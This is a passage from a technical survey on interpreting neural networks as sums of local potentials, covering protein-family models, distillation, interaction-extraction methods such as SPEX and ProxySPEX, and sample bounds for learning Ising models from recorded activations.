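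The approximation can fail when a few weights are much larger than the rest or when most weights are zero. If nearly all the weights are zero, the exact sum is short enough to compute directly. The number of potentials also limits the method, and Decelle, Furtlehner and colleagues describe going beyond order four as challenging in practice.

Decelle and colleagues tested the method on data from a known model with 51 variables in a ring, each equal to −1, 0 or 1. The model coupled neighbours and 17 triples of distant variables. They drew 100,000 samples, trained a network with 250 hidden units, and computed its potentials. The method recovered both the pair and the triple couplings. The zero-sum estimates were better, and the comparison was fair because the true couplings were the same in both gauges. Pair couplings appeared earlier in training than triples, which is one reason to suspect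 that short training contributed to di Sarra and Roudi's negative result.

"Rewriting Neural Network Features as Sums of Local Potentials" also introduces a way to detect higher-order potentials with less computation. For each pair of variables, the method computes the effect of changing both minus the sum of the separate effects, then repeats this with the other variables set at random. If the result is always the same, the pair interacts only through a pair potential. If it varies, some higher-order potential contains both variables. In the 51-variable test, this check identified the pairs that belonged to triples. It requires scoring 1,275 pairs instead of 20,825 triples, and it works for any network whose log-probability one can compute.

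### Third-order potentials in a protein family

Proteins are chains of amino acids, and related proteins in different species have similar but not identical chains. When two positions touch in the folded protein, they often change together. Pairwise models turn these correlations into couplings, and biologists use the strongest couplings to predict which positions touch.

Decelle and colleagues applied their method to PF00072, a family of proteins that bacteria use to respond to signals. They used 49,527 aligned sequences of 112 positions, with each position holding one of 20 amino acids or a gap. A model with a separate table for every triple of positions would need about 2.1 billion numbers, whereas their network, with 1,000 hidden units, had about 2.4 million weights.

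The network began to outperform two standard pairwise methods at predicting contacts only when third-order potentials appeared during training. It also reproduced three-way correlations better. Its values had a correlation of 0.80 with those in the training data, compared with 0.62 for one of the pairwise models and 0.85 for held-out real sequences.

However, the contact predictions used only the network's pair potentials. A plausible explanation is that a purely pairwise model has to distort its couplings to imitate higher-order effects, and separate third-order potentials remove that need. The evidence for this is the timing in a single protein family, and other properties of the network were also changing during training.

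### Distilling a network into a pairwise model

Most generative networks have no closed formula for their potentials, so Feinauer and colleagues trained a pairwise model to imitate the network, a procedure called distillation. They used five protein families and two types of network. One was ArDCA, an autoregressive model that predicts each amino acid from those before it. The other was a variational autoencoder, which generates a sequence from a few hidden numbers.

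The method draws sequences from a chosen distribution D and computes each one's energy, which is the negative log-probability. It then minimises

L = the average over D of (E_network(s) − E_pairwise(s))²,

where s is a sequence. For D, they compared uniformly random sequences with sequences generated by the network itself, mixed with 1% random ones so that every amino acid occurs at every position.

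The longest sequences had 77 positions, which requires about 1.3 million parameters in the pairwise model. Feinauer and colleagues prepared 10 million samples from the network to have more samples than parameters. They could calculate each energy directly for ArDCA, but for the autoencoder they had to estimate it by averaging over 5,000 settings of the hidden numbers, so 10 million energies required 50 billion evaluations. The full procedure took so much computation that they chose smaller families from the 41 available.

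Sampling from the network usually gave a much better approximation than uniform sampling. With uniform samples, the typical error for ArDCA was between 1% and 10% of the energy range, and it fell to around 1% or less with the network's own samples. Errors were larger for the autoencoder, but with its own samples they were mostly well below 10% on test sequences, and often close to 1%.

Dividing the errors by the range makes them look small, because a few extreme sequences can widen the range. If the standard deviation of the energies is a sixth of the range, an error of 1% corresponds to an R² of 0.996, but an error of 10% to only 0.64. Uniform samples may therefore approximate the network rather poorly on the sequences that matter.

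The error was largest on experimental mutation data, which consist of a natural protein and mutated versions of it. Feinauer and colleagues suggest that the network distinguishes more sharply between sequences close to its training data, which makes its energies harder to imitate there. This is a concern for interpretability because researchers often test an explanation by changing a few variables of a natural input.

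The pairwise models were nonetheless useful for predicting the effects of mutations. Feinauer and colleagues ranked mutated proteins by energy and compared the ranking with laboratory measurements. Pairwise models fitted to ArDCA's own samples performed almost exactly as well as ArDCA, while those fitted to uniform samples did worse. The same was usually true for the autoencoders. For contact prediction with ArDCA, the choice of samples made little difference.

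These results also show how easy it is to credit higher-order interactions with an improvement they did not cause. On BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, ArDCA predicted mutations better than a pairwise model trained directly on the data. But a distilled model with no interactions did about as well as ArDCA. Feinauer and colleagues think ArDCA's advantage over the pairwise model probably comes from differences in training settings, such as the strength of the penalty on large parameters. On SUMO1, another of the five proteins, the distilled model without interactions outperformed ArDCA.

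ArDCA was a favourable test case because most of its formula is already pairwise. For each position, it adds single-variable terms and pair terms involving the earlier positions, then subtracts the logarithm of a normalising sum. Only that logarithm can produce potentials above order two. A larger language model has no such structure, so it could be much further from a pairwise model.

The distillation results do not necessarily contradict the importance of third-order potentials in PF00072. Feinauer and colleagues measured how well a pairwise model can imitate a network, while Decelle and colleagues measured how well each model describes the protein family. A model can have a small average error in energy and still have a noticeable error in three-way correlations. The studies also used different networks and families, and neither group applied the other's measure to its own networks.

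### Keeping a neural remainder

A compromise is to write the pairwise part of the energy explicitly and model the rest with a neural network. Feinauer and Lucibello (2021), in *Reconstruction of Pairwise Interactions using Energy-Based Models*, defined the energy as E = E_pairwise + E_network and trained both parts together. To avoid computing the partition function, they used pseudolikelihood, which measures how well the model predicts each variable from all the others.

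They generated data from known models with 16 or 64 binary variables, random pair couplings and as many triple couplings as variables. As the triple couplings became stronger, an ordinary pairwise model recovered the pair couplings less and less accurately. Adding a network with 128 hidden units to make a hybrid model reduced the error substantially. As the amount of data increased, the hybrid's error kept falling after the pairwise model's had levelled off. With 64 variables, the hybrid also recovered the strongest triple couplings, though it underestimated some of the weaker ones.

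A neural network alone did much worse at first. With 16 variables, very wide networks approached the hybrid's accuracy but needed about a hundred times as many parameters. With 64 variables, a large gap remained even at 16,384 hidden units. Writing the pair potentials explicitly therefore makes them easier to learn as well as easier to read.

But the neural part can also contain pair potentials. Feinauer and Lucibello checked this by averaging E·sᵢsⱼ over random configurations, which gives the pair potential of the whole model up to a sign. With triples in the data, the result agreed with the explicit couplings. When the true interactions ranged from order three to order ten, the two differed significantly and the hybrid's advantage shrank. An investigator should therefore compute the couplings from the complete model instead of taking them from its pairwise part.

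In their 2022 distillation study, Feinauer and colleagues recommended this hybrid approach, with training that favors the pairwise part. But the systematic tests used artificial data designed to contain a strong pairwise part.

### Couplings in the protein language model ESM-2

Later work moved from networks trained on one protein family to language models trained on many. A single pairwise model cannot describe such a language model, because the sequences have different lengths and position 10 in one protein has no fixed relation to position 10 in another. Feinauer and colleagues suggested in 2022 that extracting a pairwise model might still work for a small region of sequence space.

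*Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs* (Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues, 2024) analyzes ESM-2, a model that predicts hidden amino acids from the rest of the sequence, one protein at a time. It uses a method called the categorical Jacobian. A Jacobian is a table of how each output responds to a small change in each input. Amino acids cannot change by a small amount, so the categorical version substitutes one for another and records how the model's scores change at every position. For a protein of 112 positions, trying all 19 alternatives at each position takes 2,128 runs, plus one for the original sequence.

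For a pairwise model, this table would contain the couplings themselves. The score for an amino acid at position j is its single-variable potential plus its couplings with the amino acids at all other positions. Substituting the amino acid at position i changes only the coupling between i and j, so the score changes by the difference between two entries in that coupling's table, regardless of the rest of the sequence.

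ESM-2's table describes only the neighbourhood of one sequence, and it might look different for another protein. A model trained to fill in hidden amino acids also makes a separate prediction for each position, and these predictions need not fit together into one probability distribution. The effect of i on j can then differ from the effect of j on i, which is impossible for a true coupling. Averaging the two gives a usable score, but that score no longer follows exactly from the model's predictions.

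Zhang and colleagues used these tables to show that ESM-2 stores statistics about which positions evolve together, much as a Markov random field does. They then hid different parts of the sequence to test how much context the model needs. It recovered its predicted contacts best from local windows of sequence, which suggests that it stores short recurring patterns, called motifs, together with their pairwise contacts. The couplings therefore depend on the model having enough context to recognise the motif. A person could read a table of couplings for one protein, but would need another set of potentials to explain why the model uses that table.

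### Image models with potentials built in

Some image models avoid the extraction problem because their features are potentials from the start. The classic example is FRAME (Filters, Random fields And Maximum Entropy), which Song-Chun Zhu, Ying Nian Wu and David Mumford developed in the late 1990s to model textures. A filter computes a weighted sum of the pixels in a small patch, for example to detect an edge. FRAME writes the log-probability of an image as

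ln P(I) = the sum over filters k and positions x of λ_k(response of filter k at x) − ln Z,

where each λ_k is a learned function of one number. Training adjusts these functions until images sampled from the model have the same distribution of filter responses as the training images. Each term depends on one patch, so the model is a Markov random field whose potentials are functions of the filter responses.

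In 2016, Jianwen Xie, Yang Lu and colleagues replaced FRAME's fixed collection of filters with a convolutional network that learns its own, and called the result a generative ConvNet. Adding the network's score to the log-density of random noise gives the log-probability up to a constant. If the score is a sum of the top layer's features over all positions, each feature is a potential, as in FRAME. Later energy-based image generators, including those that Yilun Du and Igor Mordatch published in 2019, also use a deep network as the energy, though not always as a sum over patches.

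"Local" means something different in these models. A 3 × 3 filter depends on nine pixels, so its potential can have order nine. A second layer of such filters enlarges the patch to 5 × 5 pixels and a third enlarges it to 7 × 7, so the order can reach 49. FRAME's potentials are readable because each is a simple function of one filter response and can be plotted as a curve. The features of a deep generative ConvNet are harder to interpret because each is the output of a multilayer network. Building these features in as potentials determines how they combine, but what each one computes from its patch still has to be explained.

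## Extracting potentials from classifiers and language models

A classifier gives each class a raw score, called a logit, which one can expand directly because it involves no partition function. The expansion is difficult when each variable can take many values. A word has tens of thousands of possible values, so most methods replace it with a yes/no variable that records whether the word is present or masked.

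The investigator first divides the input into parts, such as words, sentences or image patches, and chooses what will replace a masked part. The investigator then runs the network on many masked versions of the input and records one score for each. Finally, an algorithm searches for a small set of potentials that reproduces these scores. For networks that generate text, Kang and colleagues score each masked input by the average log-probability it gives to the network's answer to the complete input. This score measures how strongly the masked input still supports that answer.

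The parts can also be components inside the network. *ProxySPEX* uses attention heads, which move information between positions in a language model, and masks a head by setting its output to zero. Most studies expand only the network's final output as the score, but *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) extends the method to the activations of hidden layers.

### AND interactions

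Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has published more than 20 papers on potentials of this kind. The group applies inclusion–exclusion with the completely masked input as the reference, so the potential on a set of parts contributes only when all of them are present. They call these potentials AND interactions, or Harsanyi interactions after John Harsanyi, who defined the same quantity in 1963 for dividing the gains from cooperation in games. Dividing each AND interaction equally among its parts and adding up each part's shares gives that part's Shapley value, which the popular explanation method SHAP estimates.

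Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, prove that a network has few sizeable AND interactions under three conditions. First, there must be no interactions above some order M. Second, the average score, measured relative to the score on the completely masked input, must not fall as more parts are present. Third, when masking reduces the number of parts present from m to m′, this average must remain at least (m′/m)^p times as large, for some constant p.

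The proof works with A_k, the sum of all interactions of order k. An interaction on k parts is active in a known share of the inputs that have m parts present, so the average score over those inputs is a weighted sum of A₁, A₂ and so on. The conditions on the averages limit the growth of each A_k to roughly n^(p+δ), where n is the number of parts and δ is a correction that depends on the network. If all interactions of order k have the same sign, at most |A_k|/τ of them can have size τ or more. If the signs differ, the interactions partly cancel, and one has to divide this limit by the fraction that remains, so the bound becomes useless when the cancellation is almost complete.

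Ren and colleagues tested three language models, OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B, on 1,000 sentences. They chose ten words from each sentence as variables, which gives 1,024 possible interactions, and counted an interaction as salient if it was more than 5% as large as the largest one. The models had 29, 51 and 30 salient interactions on average, while the theoretical bounds averaged 198, 293 and 184. Between 85% and 90% of the sentences met the second condition. On the others, the models averaged more salient interactions, between 43 and 80, but still far fewer than 1,024.

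These counts support sparsity, with some reservations. More than 970 interactions fall below the threshold, and many small terms can add up to a large one. Ren and colleagues answer that the strengths fall off roughly exponentially, so most of these terms are close to zero. The set-up also lowers the apparent order, because the words outside the chosen ten stay fixed. A potential that depends on twelve words looks like one of order three if nine of those words never change.

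### Noise, OR relations and the choice of mask

Kang and colleagues object that AND interactions amplify noise, and they report that an earlier algorithm based on these interactions failed in practice for this reason. An interaction on k parts adds and subtracts 2ᵏ scores, so if the scores have independent errors, the interaction's error has 2ᵏ times the variance of a single score's error. For ten parts, the typical error is 32 times that of a single score. A zero-sum potential is an average over masks, so the errors tend to cancel.

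Ren and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend estimating small noise terms and removing them first. They also list functions whose AND interactions are not sparse, including parity and OR. Suppose a network recognises the sky if any of ten patches is blue. Expressing this rule in AND interactions takes 1,023 terms, all of size 1.

The group handles the OR problem by splitting the score into two components and expanding one in AND interactions and the other in OR interactions. According to *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* (2025), the algorithm chooses the split that minimises the total absolute size of all the interactions, after subtracting a learned noise term. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* reports about 22 salient interactions per image on MNIST and 46 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour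 photographs.

This makes the explanation shorter but not unique. With about twice as many coefficients as scores, many splits fit perfectly, and the algorithm selects a sparse one by design. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* also noted that nobody had proved sparsity for AND and OR interactions used together. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) offers a proof. Swapping "present" and "masked" turns an OR interaction into an AND interaction, so the theorem of Ren and colleagues can be applied to each component. But each component then has to satisfy the three conditions, which Ren and colleagues checked only for the complete score.

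The mask raises a more basic problem, since it is the reference input and therefore sets the gauge. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021) proves that Harsanyi's formula is the only faithful measure of these effects, but this uniqueness holds only once the mask is fixed. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) uses test functions that show how much the mask matters. One of them contains the term

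−sigmoid(−4x₁ − 4x₂ − 4x₃ + 2),

where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). This is close to an OR: it is about −0.88 when all three variables are 0 and between −0.12 and 0 otherwise. If 0 counts as masked, the expansion has seven potentials with sizes between 0.53 and 0.76. If 1 counts as masked, one potential of size 0.53 dominates, the three pair potentials shrink to 0.11 and the single-variable ones nearly vanish. The paper takes 1 as the correct choice here.

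The group therefore uses sparsity to choose the mask as well. This shortens the explanation, but the sparsest mask may not best represent a missing word or patch. Every common choice of mask has drawbacks. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that grey or black patches add artificial information to an image and that blurring leaves coarse shapes visible. For text it uses a special mask token, which it says avoids unnatural inputs, but this is doubtful for the many language models that never saw such a token in training. Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, argues that replacing a part with randomly drawn content can also distort the explanation.

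### Finding interactions without listing them

A ten-word input has 1,024 masks, so one can run the model on all of them. With 1,000 words, there are about 8 trillion sets of exactly five words alone. Kang and colleagues' method, SPEX, avoids listing these sets by assuming that only a few potentials are large. It works in the zero-sum gauge, where the potentials are also known as Fourier coefficients.

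The method controls the parts with a small number of switches. It connects each part to a random selection of them, and a part is present when an odd number of its switches are on. For example, with three parts and two switches, A and B, the method might connect part 1 to A, part 2 to B, and part 3 to both. The four switch settings then give four masked inputs: one with no parts, one with parts 1 and 3, one with parts 2 and 3, and one with parts 1 and 2.

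The number of parts present is always even, so part 3 is present only when exactly one of parts 1 and 2 is. These four runs therefore give only the sum of the potential on part 3 and the potential on the pair 1, 2. The eight potentials of the full expansion fall into four such groups of two. If at most one potential in each group is large, the sums give the sizes of the large ones without further runs.

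To find out which potential is the large one, SPEX repeats the runs with some parts flipped from present to masked or the reverse. Flipping part 3 reverses the sign of its potential but not the sign of the potential for the pair 1, 2. With more parts, the pattern of sign changes over several flips identifies the set of parts the potential depends on. SPEX chooses the flips with a BCH code, an error-correcting code from digital communications, so that it can still identify the set when smaller potentials disturb some of the signs. It does this for three random assignments of parts to switches. After identifying a potential, SPEX subtracts it from the sums for all three assignments, which can leave another large potential alone in its group.

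The number of queries is about

3 · 2ᵇ · t · log₂ n,

where b is the number of switches and t sets how many errors the code can correct. The number of groups, 2ᵇ, has to grow with the number of large potentials. Kang and colleagues mostly use b = 8 and t = 5. An input of about ten parts then takes 16,128 queries and one of 1,000 parts takes 43,008, so a hundredfold increase in length costs less than three times as much. (For inputs of up to 14 parts, running every mask is cheaper.) The setting t = 5 also makes sets of more than about five parts hard to identify, so the method is not a good test of whether larger interactions exist.

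### How well SPEX predicts masked inputs

Kang and colleagues compared SPEX with other methods on three datasets. In Sentiment, a small classifier predicts the sentiment of film reviews. In DROP and HotpotQA, the language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answers questions about a text, and HotpotQA questions require combining information from several articles. The scores below are average R² on random masks, with b = 8. Methods without interactions give each part of the input its own weight. The other methods with interactions have to list every set of parts up to a chosen size, so they work only on shorter inputs.

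| Dataset and input length | SPEX | Best method without interactions | Best rival with interactions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Sentiment, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | too slow |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 | too slow |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | too slow |

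Interactions clearly help, but on shorter inputs SPEX does only slightly better than methods that list them, and on HotpotQA it did slightly worse. Its main benefit is that it still works on long inputs. On the longest reviews, SPEX found only 82 large potentials on average, fewer than the number of words. For question answering, the potentials leave about 40% of the variance unexplained.

SHAP did very badly on this measure, with an R² of −17 on the longest reviews. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Shapley values are meant to add up to the score of the unmasked input, not to predict the scores of masked ones. *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations* (2022) proves that a simple explanation cannot in general do both.

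SPEX raises the opposite concern because its random masks remove each word with probability one half. For a 1,000-word review, nearly all masks remove between 450 and 550 words. R² therefore measures prediction on text missing about half its words, and is weak evidence about the review as written or the effect of removing one word from it.

Some results concern the original input. In HotpotQA, people labelled the sentences needed to answer each question, and SPEX recovered those sentences better than the other interaction methods. In one example with 128 sentences, its strongest third-order potential was on exactly the three labelled sentences.

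Kang and colleagues also studied a trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered incorrectly 92% of the time. Using SPEX, the researchers found a negative fourth-order potential on the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, many words in the last sentence had negative potentials, although that sentence gives a further reason not to pull the lever. Deleting it raised the model's accuracy from 11.8% to 20.8%. Because the deletion tested a prediction, it provides better evidence than a plausible story about the words.

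### ProxySPEX and its successors

Running tens of thousands of queries per input takes too much compute for large models. ProxySPEX needs fewer queries because it assumes that large potentials are hierarchical, meaning that if a set has a large potential, so do most of the sets formed by removing one part. In 20 examples each of sentiment analysis and image captioning, more than 80% of these smaller sets also had potentials among the largest.

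Part of this hierarchy comes from the gauge. The AND of three bits in the earlier example has a zero-sum potential on every subset, so it counts as perfectly hierarchical even though no smaller group of bits has any effect on its own. The finding can help in designing an algorithm, but it does not show that a network builds complex interactions out of simpler ones.

ProxySPEX runs the network on randomly masked inputs and fits gradient-boosted trees to the scores. Each tree tests whether particular parts are present and outputs a number, and each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. A path through a tree depends only on the few parts it tests, so the trees already form a sum of low-order functions, and an exact algorithm converts them into zero-sum potentials. About 200 potentials were enough to match the accuracy of the full set of trees.

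*ProxySPEX* reports the same R² as SPEX with about a tenth of the queries on two tasks, and an R² about 15–25% higher than linear regression without interactions. It used 2 to 8 times n·log₂ n masks, which is a rule of thumb rather than a proven requirement. The table compares these budgets with the number of masks needed to compute all potentials up to order two by inclusion–exclusion.

| Parts | All potentials up to order two | SPEX, b = 4 to b = 8 | ProxySPEX |
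| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 2,081 | 1,728–27,648 | 768–3,072 |
| 256 | 32,897 | 2,208–35,328 | 4,096–16,384 |
| 512 | 131,329 | 2,448–39,168 | 9,216–36,864 |

The ProxySPEX budget grows faster with length, so a tenfold saving may not hold for much longer inputs.

*ProxySPEX* looked for attention heads that could be removed from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without harming its answers to history questions. The resulting models were more accurate than those pruned using linear regression or by trying 5,000 random selections of heads. Interactions between heads in the same layer accounted for much more of the variation in late layers than in early ones, so scoring each head separately would miss more in the late layers.

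The method does worse when large potentials are not hierarchical. If the trees fit poorly, the potentials describe the trees rather than the network. Random masks also rarely reveal a response that needs many parts at once. An AND of ten words is active in only one random mask in 1,024, so missing it would barely change R². An auditor looking for a hidden trigger phrase would need masks that keep more of the text.

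*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) keeps the trees but changes the last step. ProxySPEX drops the smallest potentials and converts the rest into the user's chosen measure of interaction. Its successor, ProxySHAP, computes that measure directly from the trees, which is faster and avoids dropping the small potentials. Its accuracy still depends on how well the trees approximate the network.

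People may not be able to use the potentials even after finding them. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) reports good faithfulness for SPEX but concludes that researchers still have difficulty interpreting complex interactions between words.

### One prompt or all inputs

Each of these expansions applies only to masked versions of a single prompt. An expansion of "Her acting never fails to impress" does not predict the network's output on "Her acting always fails to impress", because no mask turns "never" into "always". A large potential on "never" and "fails" is therefore evidence about the first sentence, but it only suggests how the network handles double negatives in general.

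One can look for potentials that recur. Ren and colleagues cite earlier experiments by their group in which inputs of the same class shared many salient interactions. But Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), also from Zhang's group, concede in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* that the interactions generalise poorly, and propose extracting those that several networks share. Recurrence makes a hypothesis more credible, but it still doesn't produce a function that one can evaluate on a new prompt.

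A global expansion would need a variable for every possible word at every position. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the pair potentials for a text of only ten words would have over 100 billion entries. Global expansions are practical when each variable has few values, as in the digit classifier of Zamuner and De Los Rios, whose input pixels were each black or white. That classifier had one hidden layer, so its potentials can be calculated from its weights with a formula, as they can for a restricted Boltzmann machine.

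The second-order model was almost as accurate as the full network on test images, but its accuracy on training images was lower, at 90.1% compared with 94.8%. The higher-order potentials therefore seem partly to memorise training images, and they add little accuracy on new ones. The second-order potentials were also readable. For the digit zero, the strongest pairs linked pixels on the ring to pixels of the opposite colour in the empty centre.

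Zamuner and De Los Rios also trained networks to predict each amino acid in the RAS protein family from all the others. The networks had, by design, no potentials above order two. At most positions, the single-variable potentials alone predicted almost as well as the whole network, but pair potentials helped considerably at several others. Both examples use small networks and fixed-length inputs, and nobody has shown that a global expansion of a large language model would be similarly short.

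### How far low-order and local terms can go

There is evidence that a trained language model uses high-order interactions between tokens. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024) tracked a transformer's training using copies of a text dataset that preserve these interactions only up to a chosen order. The transformer learned low-order interactions first, and its error on them levelled off while it continued to learn higher-order ones.

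A truncated expansion should therefore describe a transformer better early in training than at the end. This is compatible with the low interaction orders that Kang and colleagues found, because the two studies measure different things. Rende and colleagues studied interactions in the distribution of text, where every token can change, while SPEX analyzes one answer to one prompt, with each word either present or missing. A model may use complex rules to decide which words in a prompt matter and then combine those words in a simple way.

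In image classification, one can test local terms by building a network that uses only them. Brendel and Bethge (2019) did this in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* with BagNet, a variant of the standard image classifier ResNet-50. BagNet computes the evidence for each class separately in every small patch and adds it up, ignoring where the patches are. It therefore cannot represent interactions between distant parts of an image, such as the position of a head relative to a tail.

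With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, BagNet's top five guesses among ImageNet's 1,000 classes included the correct one for 87.6% of images, compared with about 93% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Even with 17 × 17 patches, BagNet matched AlexNet, the network that began the deep learning boom in 2012. Local evidence is enough to achieve most of the accuracy on this task. Brendel and Bethge suggest that other deep networks may use much the same strategy with better tuning, though similar accuracy alone can't establish that.

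BagNet also makes it easy to see which patches led to a decision, because it just adds their contributions. But as with the generative ConvNets, each contribution is the output of a deep network, here applied to 1,089 pixels.

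## Learning potentials from recorded activations: what can be identified and at what sample cost

An investigator who expands a score can run the network on any input, but one who works from recorded activations has only a table of which features (columns) were active on which tokens (rows). Structure learning is working out from such a table which features interact directly, and usually how strongly. Statisticians and computer scientists have studied this problem since the 1960s, and for pairwise models they now know roughly how the number of rows needed grows.

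Let s_i be +1 when feature i is active and −1 when it is not. Most of the theory assumes that the rows are independent samples from an Ising model,

ln P(s) = the sum over pairs of A_ij·s_i·s_j + the sum over features of θ_i·s_i − ln Z.

A_ij is the coupling between features i and j. θ_i sets how often feature i is active when nothing else influences it, so it is strongly negative for a feature that is usually off. The theory also assumes that the table contains every relevant variable, which is rarely true of a network.

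Nearly every result depends on the same few quantities: the number of features n, the largest number of neighbours d that any feature has, the size η of the weakest nonzero coupling, and the width λ. A feature's total is the sum of the absolute values of its couplings and its θ_i, and λ is the largest total of any feature. The examples below use n = 24,576, the size of some SAE dictionaries for the small language model GPT-2.

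### What the samples determine

Hold every feature except i fixed. All the terms that don't contain s_i, including ln Z, are then the same whether feature i is on or off, so they cancel in the log-odds:

ln [P(s_i = +1 | the rest) / P(s_i = −1 | the rest)] = 2·(θ_i + the sum over j of A_ij·s_j).

Switching feature j from off to on changes these log-odds by 4A_ij. If every configuration has positive probability, this change is defined for every pair of features, so the distribution determines every coupling. Two Ising models with different couplings therefore have different distributions, and we can tell them apart with enough samples.

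Weak couplings take many samples to detect. If two features have a coupling of 0.01 and θ = 0, they agree in 50.5% of rows instead of 50%. With 10,000 rows, that difference is one standard error. To stand out among hundreds of millions of pairs, it has to be about six standard errors, which takes about 360,000 rows. Halving the coupling quadruples the number of rows needed.

Very strong couplings cause a different problem, which is that few rows help distinguish one graph from another. *Information-theoretic limits of selecting binary graphical models in high dimensions* (Santhanam and Wainwright, 2009) gives an example with three variables and two equal couplings. Any of the variables can be in the middle, so there are three possible graphs. If the couplings are infinite, all three variables are always equal and the graphs give the same distribution. At a coupling of 5, each joined pair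 disagrees about once in 22,000 rows, so only about one row in 11,000 contains any disagreement. Those rows reveal the middle variable, because it almost never differs from both of the others at once. The remaining rows are about equally likely under all three graphs.

SAEs tend to split one concept across several features, so near-copies are a realistic worry. It may be clear from the data that a group of features belongs together, but uncertain how the features within it are connected.

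### Trees, and why correlations are not enough

The oldest method assumes that the graph is a tree, which is a connected graph with no loops. Chow and Liu published it in 1968, and Bresler (2014) describes it in *Efficiently learning Ising models on arbitrary graphs*. The method first computes the mutual information of every pair of variables, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. It then goes through the pairs from highest to lowest mutual information and joins each pair unless this would close a loop. The resulting tree gives the data the highest likelihood of any tree. The running time grows as n² because most of the work is comparing all pairs.

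This works because correlation weakens with each step along a tree, so neighbours on a path are more strongly correlated than the variables at its ends. In a graph with loops, two neighbours can be uncorrelated. Suppose x₁ and x₂ have a coupling of 1, as do x₂ and x₃. The path through x₂ acts on x₁ and x₃ like a coupling of 0.66. If x₁ and x₃ also have a direct coupling of −0.66, the two effects cancel and x₁ and x₃ are uncorrelated. Loops can also make distant variables more strongly correlated than neighbours.

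The averages and pairwise correlations determine an Ising model in principle, but *Interaction Screening* (2016) cites results showing that recovering the graph from the correlations alone is computationally intractable in general. Someone who plans to learn the graph should therefore keep the individual rows of recorded activations, not only a table of how often each pair of features fires together.

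### Regressing each feature on the others

The couplings can be estimated by logistic regression, because the log-odds of feature i are a weighted sum of the other features. The investigator predicts each feature from all the others and reads the couplings off the coefficients, without computing the partition function. Regression combines information from different contexts, whereas directly testing whether two features are independent given all the others requires the same context to recur. With 24,576 features, the exact pattern of the other 24,574 will almost never occur twice.

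Ravikumar, Wainwright and Lafferty (2010), in *High-dimensional Ising model selection using ℓ1-regularized logistic regression*, penalise the total size of the coefficients, which sets most of them to zero, and the nonzero ones mark the neighbours. The number of samples needed grows only as d³·ln n. An earlier version of the paper, *High-Dimensional Graphical Model Selection Using ℓ1-Regularized Logistic Regression* (2008), gives a running time that grows as n⁴ when there are no more samples than features.

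The guarantee assumes that every θ_i is zero and that the model satisfies incoherence, which roughly means that features outside a neighbourhood are not too strongly correlated with the features inside it. This condition is hard to check without already knowing the graph. Bento and Montanari showed that the method fails on some simple models with long-range correlations.

Wu, Sanghavi and Dimakis (2018), in *Sparse Logistic Regression Learns All Discrete Pairwise Graphical Models*, remove the incoherence condition. They limit the total size of the coefficients to 2λ, divide each fitted coefficient by two to get a coupling, and discard every coupling smaller than η/2. This last step probably explains why their method succeeds where the earlier one can fail. Bento and Montanari's result concerns which coefficients are exactly zero, but here the fit can leave small false coefficients because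 they are removed afterwards.

To recover the graph with a failure probability of at most ρ, Wu and colleagues need a number of samples proportional to

λ²·exp(12λ)·ln(n/ρ) / η⁴.

The exponential factor comes from the step in the proof that turns accurate predictions into accurate coefficients. With enough samples, the fitted regression has nearly the lowest possible prediction loss, so its predicted probabilities are close to the true ones on average. In an Ising model of width λ, each feature has a probability of at least ½·exp(−2λ) of being on, and the same of being off, whatever the other features do. Feature j therefore varies enough that a wrong coefficient for it must cause prediction errors in at least that share of rows. This share can shrink exponentially as the width grows, so detecting the errors can take exponentially more samples.

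The theorem gives no useful guarantee for SAE features. If a feature is active on one token in 10,000, then ½·exp(−2λ) can be at most 1/10,000, so λ is at least 4.3. The factor exp(12λ) is then at least 1.6 × 10²², far more than the number of tokens in any text collection. The number of samples actually needed is probably much lower, because two features this rare would fire together about once in 100 million tokens even if they were independent.

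Wu and colleagues also cover variables with k values instead of two. Their sample bound then gains a factor of k⁴, and its exponent rises to 14λ. This matters for recording how strongly a feature fires, and not only whether it does. Going from two levels to eight multiplies k⁴ by 256. Some of this increase is unavoidable. If two variables interact only through two of their k values, the relevant combinations appear in about one row in k², so the number of samples must grow at least as fast as k².

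The paper's experiments are small. In one, on a grid of nine variables with four or six values each, the regression needed fewer samples than Klivans and Meka's algorithm. The experiments support the theory but don't show how the method performs on tens of thousands of features.

### Other ways to find the neighbours

Bresler's method builds each neighbourhood one feature at a time. To find the neighbours of feature u, it starts with an empty set S and measures how much each other feature changes the probability that u is on, given the features already in S. It adds the feature with the largest influence and repeats until no remaining feature's influence exceeds a threshold. Finally, it removes any feature whose influence disappears once the others in S are known.

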